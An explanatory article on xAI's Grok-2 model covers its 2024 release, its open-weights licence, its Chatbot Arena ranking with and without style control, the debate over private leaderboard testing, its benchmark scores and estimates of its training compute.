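# Grok-2: its Chatbot Arena ranking, training compute and the 2024 ballot-deadline complaint

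## What Grok-2 was and how it was released

Grok-2 is a large language model that the American company xAI released in beta on 13 August 2024, along with a smaller, faster version, Grok-2 mini. xAI had already entered an early version, under the alias "sus-column-r", on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The model did well there, and xAI published test scores that put it close to the best models of the time. In July, before the release, xAI's chatbot, Grok, had given users wrong information about ballot deadlines in the US presidential election. On 5 August, five secretaries of state, the officials who oversee elections in most US states, complained in an open letter to Elon Musk, xAI's founder.

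Grok is a chatbot available on Musk's social network X and elsewhere, and Grok-2 is one of several models that have generated its answers. The answers about ballot deadlines came before xAI released Grok-2, but press coverage did not always distinguish the chatbot from the model. In December 2024, Engadget's *If you're really bored, X's Grok AI chatbot is now free* referred to "the chatbot Grok-2" and then said that "the wee bot" had given out false election information earlier that year.

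### xAI, X and the Grok chatbot

Musk and eleven AI researchers founded xAI in March 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI debuts new Grok-2 and Grok-2 mini language models* (2024) reports that the company released its first model that November and then raised $6 billion to develop more. Musk already owned X, formerly Twitter, which gave xAI a way to reach users and a source of text. *Elon Musk touts uncensored AI images on X's chatbot* (Goldman, 2024) explained at the time of the Grok-2 launch that xAI built the chatbot and X offered it to paying subscribers. xAI bought X in March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed it twice, first to SpaceXAI and then to SpaceX Super Intelligence.

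Andy Thurai of Constellation Research told TechTarget (*Grok-2 intro leads to questions about xAI model openness*) that developers were running out of new training text and models differed little from one another, so access to the stream of posts on X could give Grok an edge. But he also thought some organisations might not want xAI to train models on their posts. Arun Chandrasekaran of Gartner thought Grok might persuade more X users to pay for a subscription.

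### Some basic terms

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word (a "token"), and it writes answers by predicting one token after another. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that developers use to score and compare models. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Researchers count it in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the parameters for download, usually under a licence, so that other people can run the model on their own machines.

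### The August 2024 beta

Grok has run on a succession of models, of which these are the main ones:

| Model | Release | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023, as a preview for selected paying users of X | March 2024 |
| Grok-1.5 | 15 May 2024, to all X Premium subscribers | None |
| Grok-2 and Grok-2 mini | 13 August 2024, in beta | August 2025, Grok-2 only |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | None as of late 2026 |
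| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | None |

xAI's *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024) presented Grok-2 as "a significant step forward" from Grok-1.5 in conversation, programming and reasoning. Grok-2 mini was faster but somewhat lower in quality. X Premium and Premium+ subscribers could use both models through the Grok tab in the X app. Premium, the cheaper tier, cost at least $8 a month or $84 a year, according to PPC Land.

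xAI also advertised the use of live posts from X. A model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, so by itself it has no knowledge of anything that happened afterwards. Grok gets round this by retrieval: the system searches X for posts that bear on the user's question and passes them to the model, which then has to work out which of them are relevant and compose an answer from them. The result can be very current. It also depends on what people happen to be posting.

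Several parts of the announcement described things users had not yet received. xAI wrote that both models were "currently in beta" on X, and SiliconANGLE and TechTarget both reported that subscribers could use both from the start. TestingCatalog, a site that tracks new software features, reported instead that only Grok-2 mini was available at first and that the full Grok-2 came later. It based the date of the full model's release on a 20 August post by an X user, Alex Volkov, who had noticed that xAI was "starting to rollout" the model.

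One user's sighting is weak evidence for an exact date, and some subscribers may have had the full model a little earlier or later. It is more certain that Grok-2 mini came first, because an xAI engineer, Igor Babuschkin, explained why the full model was delayed. In a post that VentureBeat reproduced, he wrote that two colleagues had taken three days to rewrite the software that runs the models. Grok-2 mini now ran twice as fast, he wrote, and xAI could finally serve "the big Grok 2 model" at a reasonable speed. The big model was harder to serve because it needed several servers working together for each answer. Most of the first week's impressions of "Grok-2" on X were therefore probably of Grok-2 mini.

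Users also had to wait until 28 October for Grok to interpret their images. When xAI announced Grok-2, it credited the model with advanced abilities in "both text and vision" but promised only a preview of the visual abilities "soon".

The developer service took longer still. xAI had promised an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model, for later in August. Musk announced that it was live on 21 October. xAI's documentation listed Grok-2 and Grok-2 mini, but when VentureBeat's reporter tried the service, he could reach only a model called "Grok-beta". xAI's *API Public Beta* (2024), dated 4 November, described grok-beta as a preview of a new model "in the final stages of development" and announced $25 of free credit a month for every developer. A model with Grok-2 in its name reached the API only in December, four months after Grok-2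 was announced.

### How xAI tested the model in-house

Besides using benchmarks and the public vote on Chatbot Arena, xAI had its own evaluation procedure. Staff called AI Tutors gave Grok tasks meant to resemble real users' requests. For each task, they compared two answers from Grok and picked the better one according to xAI's written guidelines. The company focused on whether the answers followed instructions and gave accurate information. xAI reported that Grok-2 had improved markedly at reasoning about retrieved material, for instance at noticing missing information, following a sequence of events and discarding irrelevant posts.

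xAI itself called this process comparable to the Arena's, and in form it is, since both rest on a choice between two answers. But visitors to the Arena ask whatever they like and judge by their own taste, whereas the tutors worked to their employer's rules. The rules may well have made the tutors the better judges of accuracy, which a casual visitor seldom checks. On the other hand, a contest in which both answers come from Grok can only show that one version of Grok is better than another. It gives no information about how Grok-2 compared with the models of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. In describing the procedure xAI also left out how many tutors took part, how many answers they compared and what the guidelines contained, so nobody outside the company could repeat the test.

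### From subscribers to everyone

Grok was a paid product until late 2024. xAI tested free access in a few places, including New Zealand, in November and opened Grok to all X users on 6 December. Engadget reported that free users were limited to ten messages every two hours and three image analyses a day. According to PPC Land, they also needed an account at least seven days old and a verified phone number.

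The two outlets disagree about whether Grok-2 mini was still available. Engadget, relying on a user's post, reported that X had removed it, leaving Grok-2 as the only choice. About a week later, PPC Land listed a separate allowance of twenty questions per two hours for Grok-2 mini. That larger allowance may be left over from the November trial, but neither report is conclusive.

On 14 December xAI announced that it was giving all users a new version of Grok-2, which it described as three times faster, more accurate and better in languages other than English. Paying subscribers kept higher limits and first access to new features. By then Grok could also search the web as well as X and add citations to its answers. Developers got the new version as grok-2-1212, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. From then on, "Grok-2" referred to at least two models, and the votes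 and scores from August 2024 are for the older one.

Grok-2 was xAI's leading model for six months. Grok 3 replaced it on 17 February 2025. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that the new model outscored Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o on tests of mathematics, science and programming. X raised the price of Premium+ from $22 to $40 a month within hours of the launch, though free users got access to Grok 3 three days later. Grok 4 followed in July. Real Python's *Grok* describes a late-2026 line-up for developers that runs from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.7 and no longer includes Grok-2.

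### The weights and the argument over "open source"

At launch, xAI did not publish Grok-2's weights, code or any technical description, though it had been more open with Grok-1. It released the weights a year later, in August 2025, when the model was two generations old. Musk called the model "Grok 2.5", a name xAI had not used before, in a post saying that it "was our best model last year" and "is now open source" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*). xAI's download page, *Grok 2*, uses the plain name and describes the model only as one "trained and used at xAI in 2024". Neither name shows whether the files hold the August version, the December version or something in between, so tests of the downloaded model may not be a reliable check on xAI's claims of August 2024.

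The download consists of 42 files and takes up about 500 gigabytes (GB). Running the model requires eight GPUs, the specialised chips used for such models, each with more than 40 GB of memory. A company or university laboratory might have this equipment, but it is well beyond an ordinary home computer. Beebom, in *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months*, gave the model's size as 268 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, that comes to 536 GB, close to the size of the download. Under xAI's instructions, the model runs with each parameter reduced to one byte, which halves the total to 268 GB and lets it fit into the roughly 320 GB that eight such chips provide.

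The version of the licence that xAI (2025) last updated on 4 November lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model for research and other non-commercial purposes. Commercial users must also follow xAI's acceptable use policy. Anyone who distributes the model, or a product built on it, must display the words "Powered by xAI". Users may fine-tune Grok-2 (train it further) for their own purposes, but they may not use the model or its outputs to train or improve another general-purpose AI model. xAI can revoke the licence, and a user who sues anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright loses it immediately. The main points of the original August licence, as The Decoder summarised them in *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, were the same.

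The November text contradicts itself on the use of outputs. Its second section bans using them to train other models, but under its fourth section the agreement places no restrictions on "any use, modification, or sharing of any outputs". xAI and a developer who wanted to train a model on text from Grok-2 could each cite a clause in their favor.

Much of the press adopted Musk's phrase "open source". Jiang, in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, described the release as part of a contest to make AI products free for anyone to use, modify and share. The licence largely allows this. Critics had two complaints.

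One criticism was about the licence. Software developers generally reserve "open source" for licences that let people use a program for any purpose, and the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, keeps the best-known list of licences that qualify. Grok-1 came out under one of these, the Apache 2.0 licence, but Grok-2 did not. Tech Newsday, in *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5*, concluded that the release met no definition of open source because the licence limits commercial use, bans training competing models and can be revoked by xAI. The AI engineer Tim Kellogg called the licence "custom with some anti-competitive terms". The ban on training rival models looks even more awkward given Musk's testimony in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, that xAI had "partly" developed Grok by distillation, which meant training it on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

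The other complaint was about what xAI did not release. The European Open Source AI Index, in *Grok 2* (2026), found the weights of the finished model and usage instructions, but no training code, no information about the training data and no technical paper. This does not support Techzine's statement, in *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source*, that both the code and the weights were openly available. A better licence would not have filled those gaps. The Open Source Initiative, in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, also distinguishes open weights from open source, even for models whose licences it approves.

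The critics have the stronger argument, and "open weights" is the accurate term for what xAI released. Outsiders can use the files to count Grok-2's parameters and test the model on their own questions. But the files do not show what text xAI trained it on or how much, and without knowing the amount, outsiders can only estimate the training compute.

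## Grok-2's ranking on Chatbot Arena

Until xAI published the weights, the best-known independent evidence about Grok-2 came from Chatbot Arena. LMSYS, a research group with members at UC Berkeley and four other universities, ran the site in 2024. Grok-2 shared second place in late August that year, but dropped to fifth when LMSYS adjusted the scores for the length and formatting of answers. The same adjustment moved Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth.

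### How votes become scores

A visitor to the Arena types any prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, "tie" or "both are bad". Visitors can keep chatting with both models before voting, and the site reveals the models' names only afterward. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) reports that the site also filters out conversations that mention a model or company by name, since these could reveal which models are answering. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes, which agreed well with those of expert raters.

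Simply counting wins would be unfair, because a model that meets weak opponents wins more often. LMSYS therefore used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for estimating strength from contests between pairs. It gives every model a score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one model beats the other. If A's score is d points higher than B's, the chance that A wins is

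1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With no gap, A's chance of winning is 50%. For a gap of 20 points, 10^(−20/400) is about 0.89, so the chance is 1/1.89, or about 53%. A 100-point gap gives only 64%. Models a few places apart on the leaderboard can therefore be very hard to distinguish in a single comparison.

The Arena's software chooses the set of scores that best predicts the votes already cast. For any trial set, the formula gives a probability for the result of each vote. The penalty for each vote is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, so confident wrong predictions receive the largest penalties. The final scores are those with the lowest average penalty. Many people, including xAI, call them Elo scores after the chess rating system, although the Arena fits all the votes together instead of updating the ratings after every game.

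Chatbot Arena ranks are approximate because each score has a confidence interval, a range that allows for the luck involved in a limited number of votes. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so several models can share a rank. Chiang and colleagues chose this rule because it rarely places a model below its true rank. The rule particularly favors new models, since a model with few votes has a wide interval and fewer models are clearly above it.

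### The test of sus-column-r

LMSYS allowed developers to test unreleased models under false names. Willison (2024) quoted the rule on his blog on 30 April, so xAI was using an established procedure when it entered an early version of Grok-2 as sus-column-r. A related model may have appeared on the Arena in July, when The Rundown AI's *OpenAI's new AI code named 'Strawberry'* reported that two models named "column-r" and "column-u" had appeared and did not identify their developer. The similar names suggest a connection, but xAI's announcement mentioned only sus-column-r.

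LMSYS published the result on 14 August, the day after the release, in a post reproduced in Maginative's *xAI launches Grok 2 models with image generation capabilities* (2024). With over 12,000 votes, sus-column-r ranked third overall, level with GPT-4o, and second in coding. Beebom's *Elon Musk’s Grok-2 Beta Launched; Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* lists the two models above it as ChatGPT-4o-latest and an experimental version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. ChatGPT-4o-latest was an update that OpenAI had been quietly testing in ChatGPT. Its score was 1314, according to Beebom's *ChatGPT Got a Secret Update Last Week*. The "GPT-4o" that sus-column-r matched was presumably an older version.

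xAI claimed that the early version was outperforming Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo. By the Arena's scores this was true, but the choice of rivals was flattering, since GPT-4 Turbo was no longer OpenAI's strongest model. xAI did not hide the others. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk drops Grok 2* noted that ChatGPT-4o and Gemini both stood above Grok-2 on xAI's own chart. Beebom's headline, by contrast, had Grok-2 outperforming "ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini", although the article placed it below versions of two of them.

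By 28 August LMSYS was listing the released models under their own names. Grok-2 was tied for second with two experimental versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, behind ChatGPT-4o-latest. Grok-2 mini, the smaller of xAI's two models, was tied for sixth with four others, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's largest model, Llama 3.1 405B.

xAI did not open its developer service until October, so LMSYS presumably reached both models through private access that xAI provided. Outsiders had no easy way to check that these were the same models that answered subscribers on X.

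### Length and formatting

Users had been asking LMSYS why GPT-4o mini, another small model, ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, published on 28 August 2024, offered the explanation that an answer's style strongly affected votes, separately from its content. To estimate this effect, LMSYS recalculated the scores with "style control".

The method adds four measurements to each contest: the length of the answers in tokens and the number of headers, lists and bold passages in them. For each measurement, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' values by their sum. A 20-token gap therefore counts as only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then fitted the votes again, with the predicted chance of a win depending on the gap between the models' scores plus each style difference multiplied by a coefficient.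 The software estimated the coefficients and the scores together from the votes. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the length coefficient accounts for that advantage and the models' scores no longer include it.

Length was by far the most important factor, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. LMSYS had rescaled the measurements to make these numbers comparable. If it did so in the usual way, by dividing by the standard deviation, a fairly ordinary advantage in length was worth about 43 Arena points, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists was probably due to length, since answers with more lists are also longer.

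The adjustment changed the order of the leading models considerably, both on all prompts and on the more demanding ones that LMSYS grouped as "hard prompts":

| Model | All prompts | All prompts, style control | Hard prompts | Hard prompts, style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| **Grok-2** | **2** | **5** | **2** | **4** |
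| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 11 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| **Grok-2 mini** | **6** | **18** | **5** | **13** |

xAI's launch claim held up well against GPT-4 Turbo, which Grok-2 beat in all four rankings. Grok-2's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet disappeared after the adjustment, when Claude was one place ahead in the ranking for all prompts and three places ahead in the ranking for hard prompts. A one-place difference is too small to show that Claude was the better model, but it undermines the claim that Grok-2 was better.

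Grok-2 mini fell much further. Controlling for either length or formatting alone moved it to fifteenth on all prompts. On hard prompts, controlling for length moved it to twelfth and controlling for formatting moved it to eighth. Some of the drop may be because models in the middle of the leaderboard often have similar scores, so losing a few points can lower a model by several places. Still, a fall of twelve places suggests that much of mini's original rank came from how it presented its answers.

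LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational. It had not compared answers that differed only in length, so it could not be sure that length itself had won the votes. Longer answers may also be better. On a reasoning question, for example, a model that works through the problem step by step writes more and is more likely to reach the right answer. Style control could then remove some of the effect of the model's skill along with the effect of its style. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials to settle this. Until someone does, the adjusted ranks for Grok-2 and Grok-2 mini may be too low, although the original ranks were probably too high.

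The Arena's operators evidently considered the adjustment an improvement, because style control later became the default for the chat leaderboard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* implies this change in its entry for 26 August 2025, which said the search leaderboard would return to rankings without style control because style affected votes differently there.

### Private testing

Anonymous tests are another problem because a developer can enter several versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies had done this on a large scale. Meta alone had 27 private versions in the Arena before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this interest.

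Choosing the best of several versions' scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Each score depends partly on the version's strength and partly on luck in the votes. The highest score is likely to belong to a version that had good luck, so on average it overstates that version's strength. The expected error grows as a developer tries more versions.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real Arena in March 2025. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers that the copies were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. In a second test, they entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The trial with identical copies is better evidence than the simulation they also ran, because they report the simulation's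 results inconsistently. They give a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

Chatbot Arena's operators, who had by then renamed the site LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped. They did overlap, since each score had a margin of roughly 21 points either way. If these were 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But the overlap does not refute the criticism that a developer can pick the luckier of two scores. With margins of this size, choosing the higher score would gain a developer about 6 points on average.

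The more serious disagreement was about how large the gain could become. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena said that one version might outscore another because it was better or because it was lucky. It considered helping developers find better versions part of a benchmark's job, and said that an advantage from luck fades as new votes come in. Using a simulation based on real Arena data, LMArena estimated that luck would give a developer who tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes each an advantage of about 11 points, which would raise the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 52%.

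The operators have the stronger argument about how much luck can raise a score, at least for a model with many votes. The error in a score shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so quadrupling the votes halves the error. If xAI had picked sus-column-r from 50 versions with 12,000 votes each, LMArena's estimate implies that luck would have added only 5 or 6 points. That might have raised the model a place or two among closely matched rivals, but it could not have lifted a mediocre model to third.

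There appears to be no public count of how many versions of Grok-2 xAI tested. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues looked for private models by asking unnamed models who had made them. They traced one, "anonymous-test", to xAI. LMArena replied that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for companies like xAI and OpenAI. This would put xAI's total at about three or four. These figures come from the period when xAI was preparing and launching Grok 3, so they don't show how many models it tested in the summer of 2024.

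Singh and colleagues found that one of xAI's models took part in 22% of the Arena's contests on its busiest day. The peak was 34% for Google and OpenAI and 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up. Frequent appearances give a developer more examples of what Arena users ask, though they do not in themselves raise a model's score. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to make the site more useful to visitors.

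Such examples can be valuable for training. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. On a set of 500 Arena prompts, the version trained without Arena data beat Llama 3.1 8B in 23.5% of comparisons, while the version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the model got better at Arena questions without gaining general knowledge. LMArena objected that a language model, not human voters, had judged these comparisons. The experiment is not evidence that xAI trained Grok-2 this way.

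LMArena also denied that its testing policy was secret, since it had published the policy in March 2024 and any developer could use it. The Decoder quoted the operators as calling it "a positive thing" if early tests helped developers meet people's preferences. That defence is weaker when preferences depend so heavily on length, because a developer who tests several versions and keeps the most popular may just be choosing the one that writes the longest answers.

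The operators have since changed some of their rules and shortened the site's name to Arena. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, still allows developers to test several versions anonymously and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a public limit on the number of versions, such as three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. Arena has adopted neither proposal.

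LMArena has partly addressed the problem of lucky early votes. Since September 2025, a model that was first tested anonymously carries a "preliminary" label until enough people have voted on it after its release. LMArena had originally promised this label only for developers that tested more than ten versions at once. Developers who want a score on the leaderboard before their model is publicly available must now also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Neither rule existed in August 2024, when xAI announced Grok-2 with the score of what it called an "early version".

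## Benchmark scores and the training compute estimate

Arena votes reflect people's preferences, which depend partly on style. Benchmarks largely avoid this problem because their questions have known correct answers. xAI published Grok-2's scores on eight benchmarks at launch. The model came first on only one but was close to the best models of the time on most of the others. Its training compute is much less certain. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, estimates it at 3.0×10^25 FLOP, relying heavily on statements by xAI and Musk that are hard to reconcile.

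### xAI's own results

xAI published these scores on six of the eight benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Grok-1.5 | Grok-2 mini | Grok-2 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 35.9% | 51.0% | 56.0% | 53.6% | **59.6%** |
| MMLU-Pro | Hard multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 51.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% | 72.6% | **76.1%** |
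| MATH | Problems from mathematics competitions | 50.6% | 73.0% | 76.1% | **76.6%** | 71.1% |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks, graded by running the code | 74.1% | 85.7% | 88.4% | 90.2% | **92.0%** |
| MathVista | Mathematical questions about diagrams, charts and other images | 52.8% | 68.1% | **69.0%** | 63.8% | 67.7% |
| DocVQA | Questions about images of documents | 85.6% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 92.8% | **95.2%** |

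Grok-2 scored much higher than Grok-1.5 on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MATH. On GPQA, Grok-1.5 scored about 36% and Grok-2 about 56%. Guessing would score about 25%, because each question has four possible answers. Grok-2 gained about 25 points over Grok-1.5 on both MMLU-Pro and MATH.

Grok-2 beat GPT-4 Turbo on all eight benchmarks, GPT-4o on four and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two, MATH and MathVista. Two benchmarks are missing from the table. Grok-2 scored 87.5% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 66.1% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, and was below both GPT-4o and Claude on each. Some of the gaps are small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so Claude's lead of 3.6 points comes to about six problems.

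xAI claimed "state-of-the-art performance" on MathVista and DocVQA. Its own figures support the claim for MathVista but not for DocVQA, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 1.6 points ahead. Users could not check either result at the time, because Grok did not yet interpret images. VentureBeat went much further than xAI and reported that Grok-2 and Grok-2 mini outperformed all other models on all eight benchmarks. That was true only of MathVista.

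The comparisons are also imprecise, because developers can ask the same questions in different ways. xAI's notes attribute the OpenAI scores to a May 2024 release and the Anthropic scores to a June 2024 release, so xAI probably copied published results instead of testing those models itself. On four of the benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and MathVista, xAI gave Grok-2 no worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. It did not specify how the other companies had tested their models. xAI also left out ChatGPT-4o-latest, the model at the top of the Arena.

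Grok-2 may also have seen some of the questions during training. Most of these benchmarks are public, and copies of the questions and answers circulate online. A model trained on them can score well partly from memory. Outsiders cannot rule this out without information about Grok-2's training data.

Grok-2 mini trailed Grok-2 by less than a point on MathVista and DocVQA and by five points on GPQA, and it beat GPT-4 Turbo on six of the eight benchmarks. But it placed nine spots below GPT-4 Turbo in the Arena's style-controlled ranking. Benchmarks cover a narrower range of tasks than Arena visitors' prompts, so mini may have been better at exam questions than at ordinary requests. Its developers may also have trained it with such exams in mind.

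### Independent tests

Epoch AI's *Grok 3* compares Grok 3 with an xAI model dated 12 December 2024, almost certainly grok-2-1212, the version of Grok-2 that xAI released that month. In Epoch AI's tests, that model scored 54% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 of the hardest GPQA questions. If xAI used the same set, its own figure of 56.0% for the August version was only about four questions higher. This is good evidence that xAI did not greatly exaggerate its GPQA score. The December model also scored 64% on the hardest level of MATH, but xAI's 76.1% covered easier problems too, so the two results are not comparable.

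Epoch also combines results from more than 45 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which does not require all models to have taken the same tests. The December model scores 130, and a model listed simply as Grok-2 scores 131. The two scores come from slightly different sets of benchmarks, so the one-point gap is no reason to think that either version was better.

The index has no natural unit, so its scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Grok 3 scores 138, eight points above the December version of Grok-2. That gap corresponds to a lead of 14 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 25 on the hardest level of MATH. The best model on Epoch's list scores 173. Grok-2 shared second place on the Arena in August 2024, but its December version now ranks 164th of the 248 models on the list.

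### How Epoch estimates training compute

Models trained with more compute tend to perform better, and regulators use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. Developers seldom publish the figure, but Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main ways to work it out.

The more reliable method is to count the operations. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

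training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. Training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens would take 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch's figure for that model.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the training run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another, and Epoch gives 30-50% as typical for large runs. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format often used for training. Buntz (2025) reported in *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI ‘Colossus’* that xAI cited up to four times that speed, but the higher figure applies to less precise 8-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip some of the arithmetic.

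Llama 3.1 405B offers a check on the hardware method. R&D World reports that its training took roughly 31 million hours on H100s, counting each chip separately. At full speed, the chips could have performed 1.1×10^26 operations in that time. Epoch's figure of 3.8×10^25 is 34% of this, within the normal range.

If a developer reveals too little for either method, Epoch estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to performance across models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the new model's score. When Epoch tested this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

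Epoch's estimates for Grok-2 and some comparable models use a mixture of these methods:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Main basis | Epoch's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10^25 | Hardware and training time | Low-precision |
| **Grok-2** | **3.0×10^25** | **Hardware, training time and company statements** | **High-precision** |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6×10^25 | Benchmark scores | Low-precision |
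| GPT-4o | 3.8×10^25 | Benchmark scores | Low-precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | Parameters and tokens | High-precision |
| Grok 3 | 4.6×10^26 | Apparently the same as for Grok-2 | High-precision |

Epoch inferred GPT-4o's compute from its performance, so it would be circular to conclude from these figures that xAI matched GPT-4o with less compute. Epoch advises against using such estimates to study how compute affects performance.

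Llama 3.1 405B is a better comparison because its training compute figure does not depend on benchmark scores. Grok-2 beat it on five of the seven benchmarks for which xAI listed a Llama score, and Epoch's compute estimate for Grok-2 is about a fifth lower. That would suggest xAI trained its model somewhat more efficiently, but only if the Grok-2 estimate is accurate to within a fifth.

Epoch's estimate of Grok-2's training compute is probably less precise than its "high-precision" label suggests. Epoch's database uses three confidence levels. The highest, "Confident", allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction, and the others allow for factors of 10 and 31. Epoch does not explain how "high-precision" relates to these levels. If it is equivalent to "Confident", Grok-2's compute could be anywhere from 1×10^25 to 9×10^25 FLOP. Even this range may be too narrow, because Epoch's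 rules usually class an estimate as "Speculative" if it rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported training time and hardware. For Grok-2, reports of the number of chips alone differ by a factor of three.

### The conflicting chip counts

In spring 2024, Musk told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that training Grok-2 took about 20,000 H100s, Data Center Dynamics reported. In July, he wrote on X that xAI had trained the model on 24,000 H100s from the cloud company Oracle and was fine-tuning it and fixing bugs, according to Mobile World Live. The Decoder (2024) also reported that xAI had leased 24,000 chips to train Grok-2. That September, Hetzner (2024) put the number at around 15,000 in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, without naming a source.

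The lowest GPU count comes from Buntz, who wrote in a report on the February 2025 launch of Grok 3 that xAI had trained Grok-2 on "just 8,000 GPUs". Business Today's *The Birth of Grok-3*, a dramatised retelling, attributes a similar number to an xAI engineer, who blamed problems with cooling and power. In this version, Musk then put the effective number at about 6,500 and mentioned 80% efficiency. Since 80% of 8,000 is 6,400, he was probably adjusting the engineer's figure, not disputing it.

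These numbers may describe different things. A company can rent 24,000 chips and use only a third of them for its main training run, while the rest run experiments or stand idle. Musk also had reasons to emphasise a high count in 2024, when it made xAI look like a serious competitor to OpenAI, and a low count for Grok-2 at the Grok 3 launch, when it made Colossus, xAI's new data centre in Memphis, look like a bigger advance.

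Epoch's estimate can be turned into a training time for each count. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 chips perform 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8×10^18 operations per second. Dividing 3×10^25 by this gives 3.75 million seconds, or about 43 days. The other counts give these results:

| Number of H100s | Days at 30% utilisation | Days at 40% | Days at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 48 | 36 | 29 |
| 20,000 | 58 | 43 | 35 |
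| 15,000 | 77 | 58 | 46 |
| 8,000 | 145 | 109 | 87 |

All of the chip counts are possible. Musk announced Grok-2 in March 2024 and said in early July that xAI was fine-tuning it, a stage that follows the main training run. A 109-day run could have finished by then if it began by about 22 March. The Decoder reported that Musk had originally planned to release the model in May. That plan would make sense if he expected 20,000 chips to finish the run in six weeks, and a shortage of working chips could explain the delay until August. But Musk blamed part of the delay on the time needed to remove other language models' output from the training data.

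The chip counts cannot confirm Epoch's estimate, because each count is consistent with it for some plausible training time. If the run lasted 90 days at 40% utilisation, 8,000 chips would have performed 2.5×10^25 operations and 24,000 chips would have performed 7.5×10^25.

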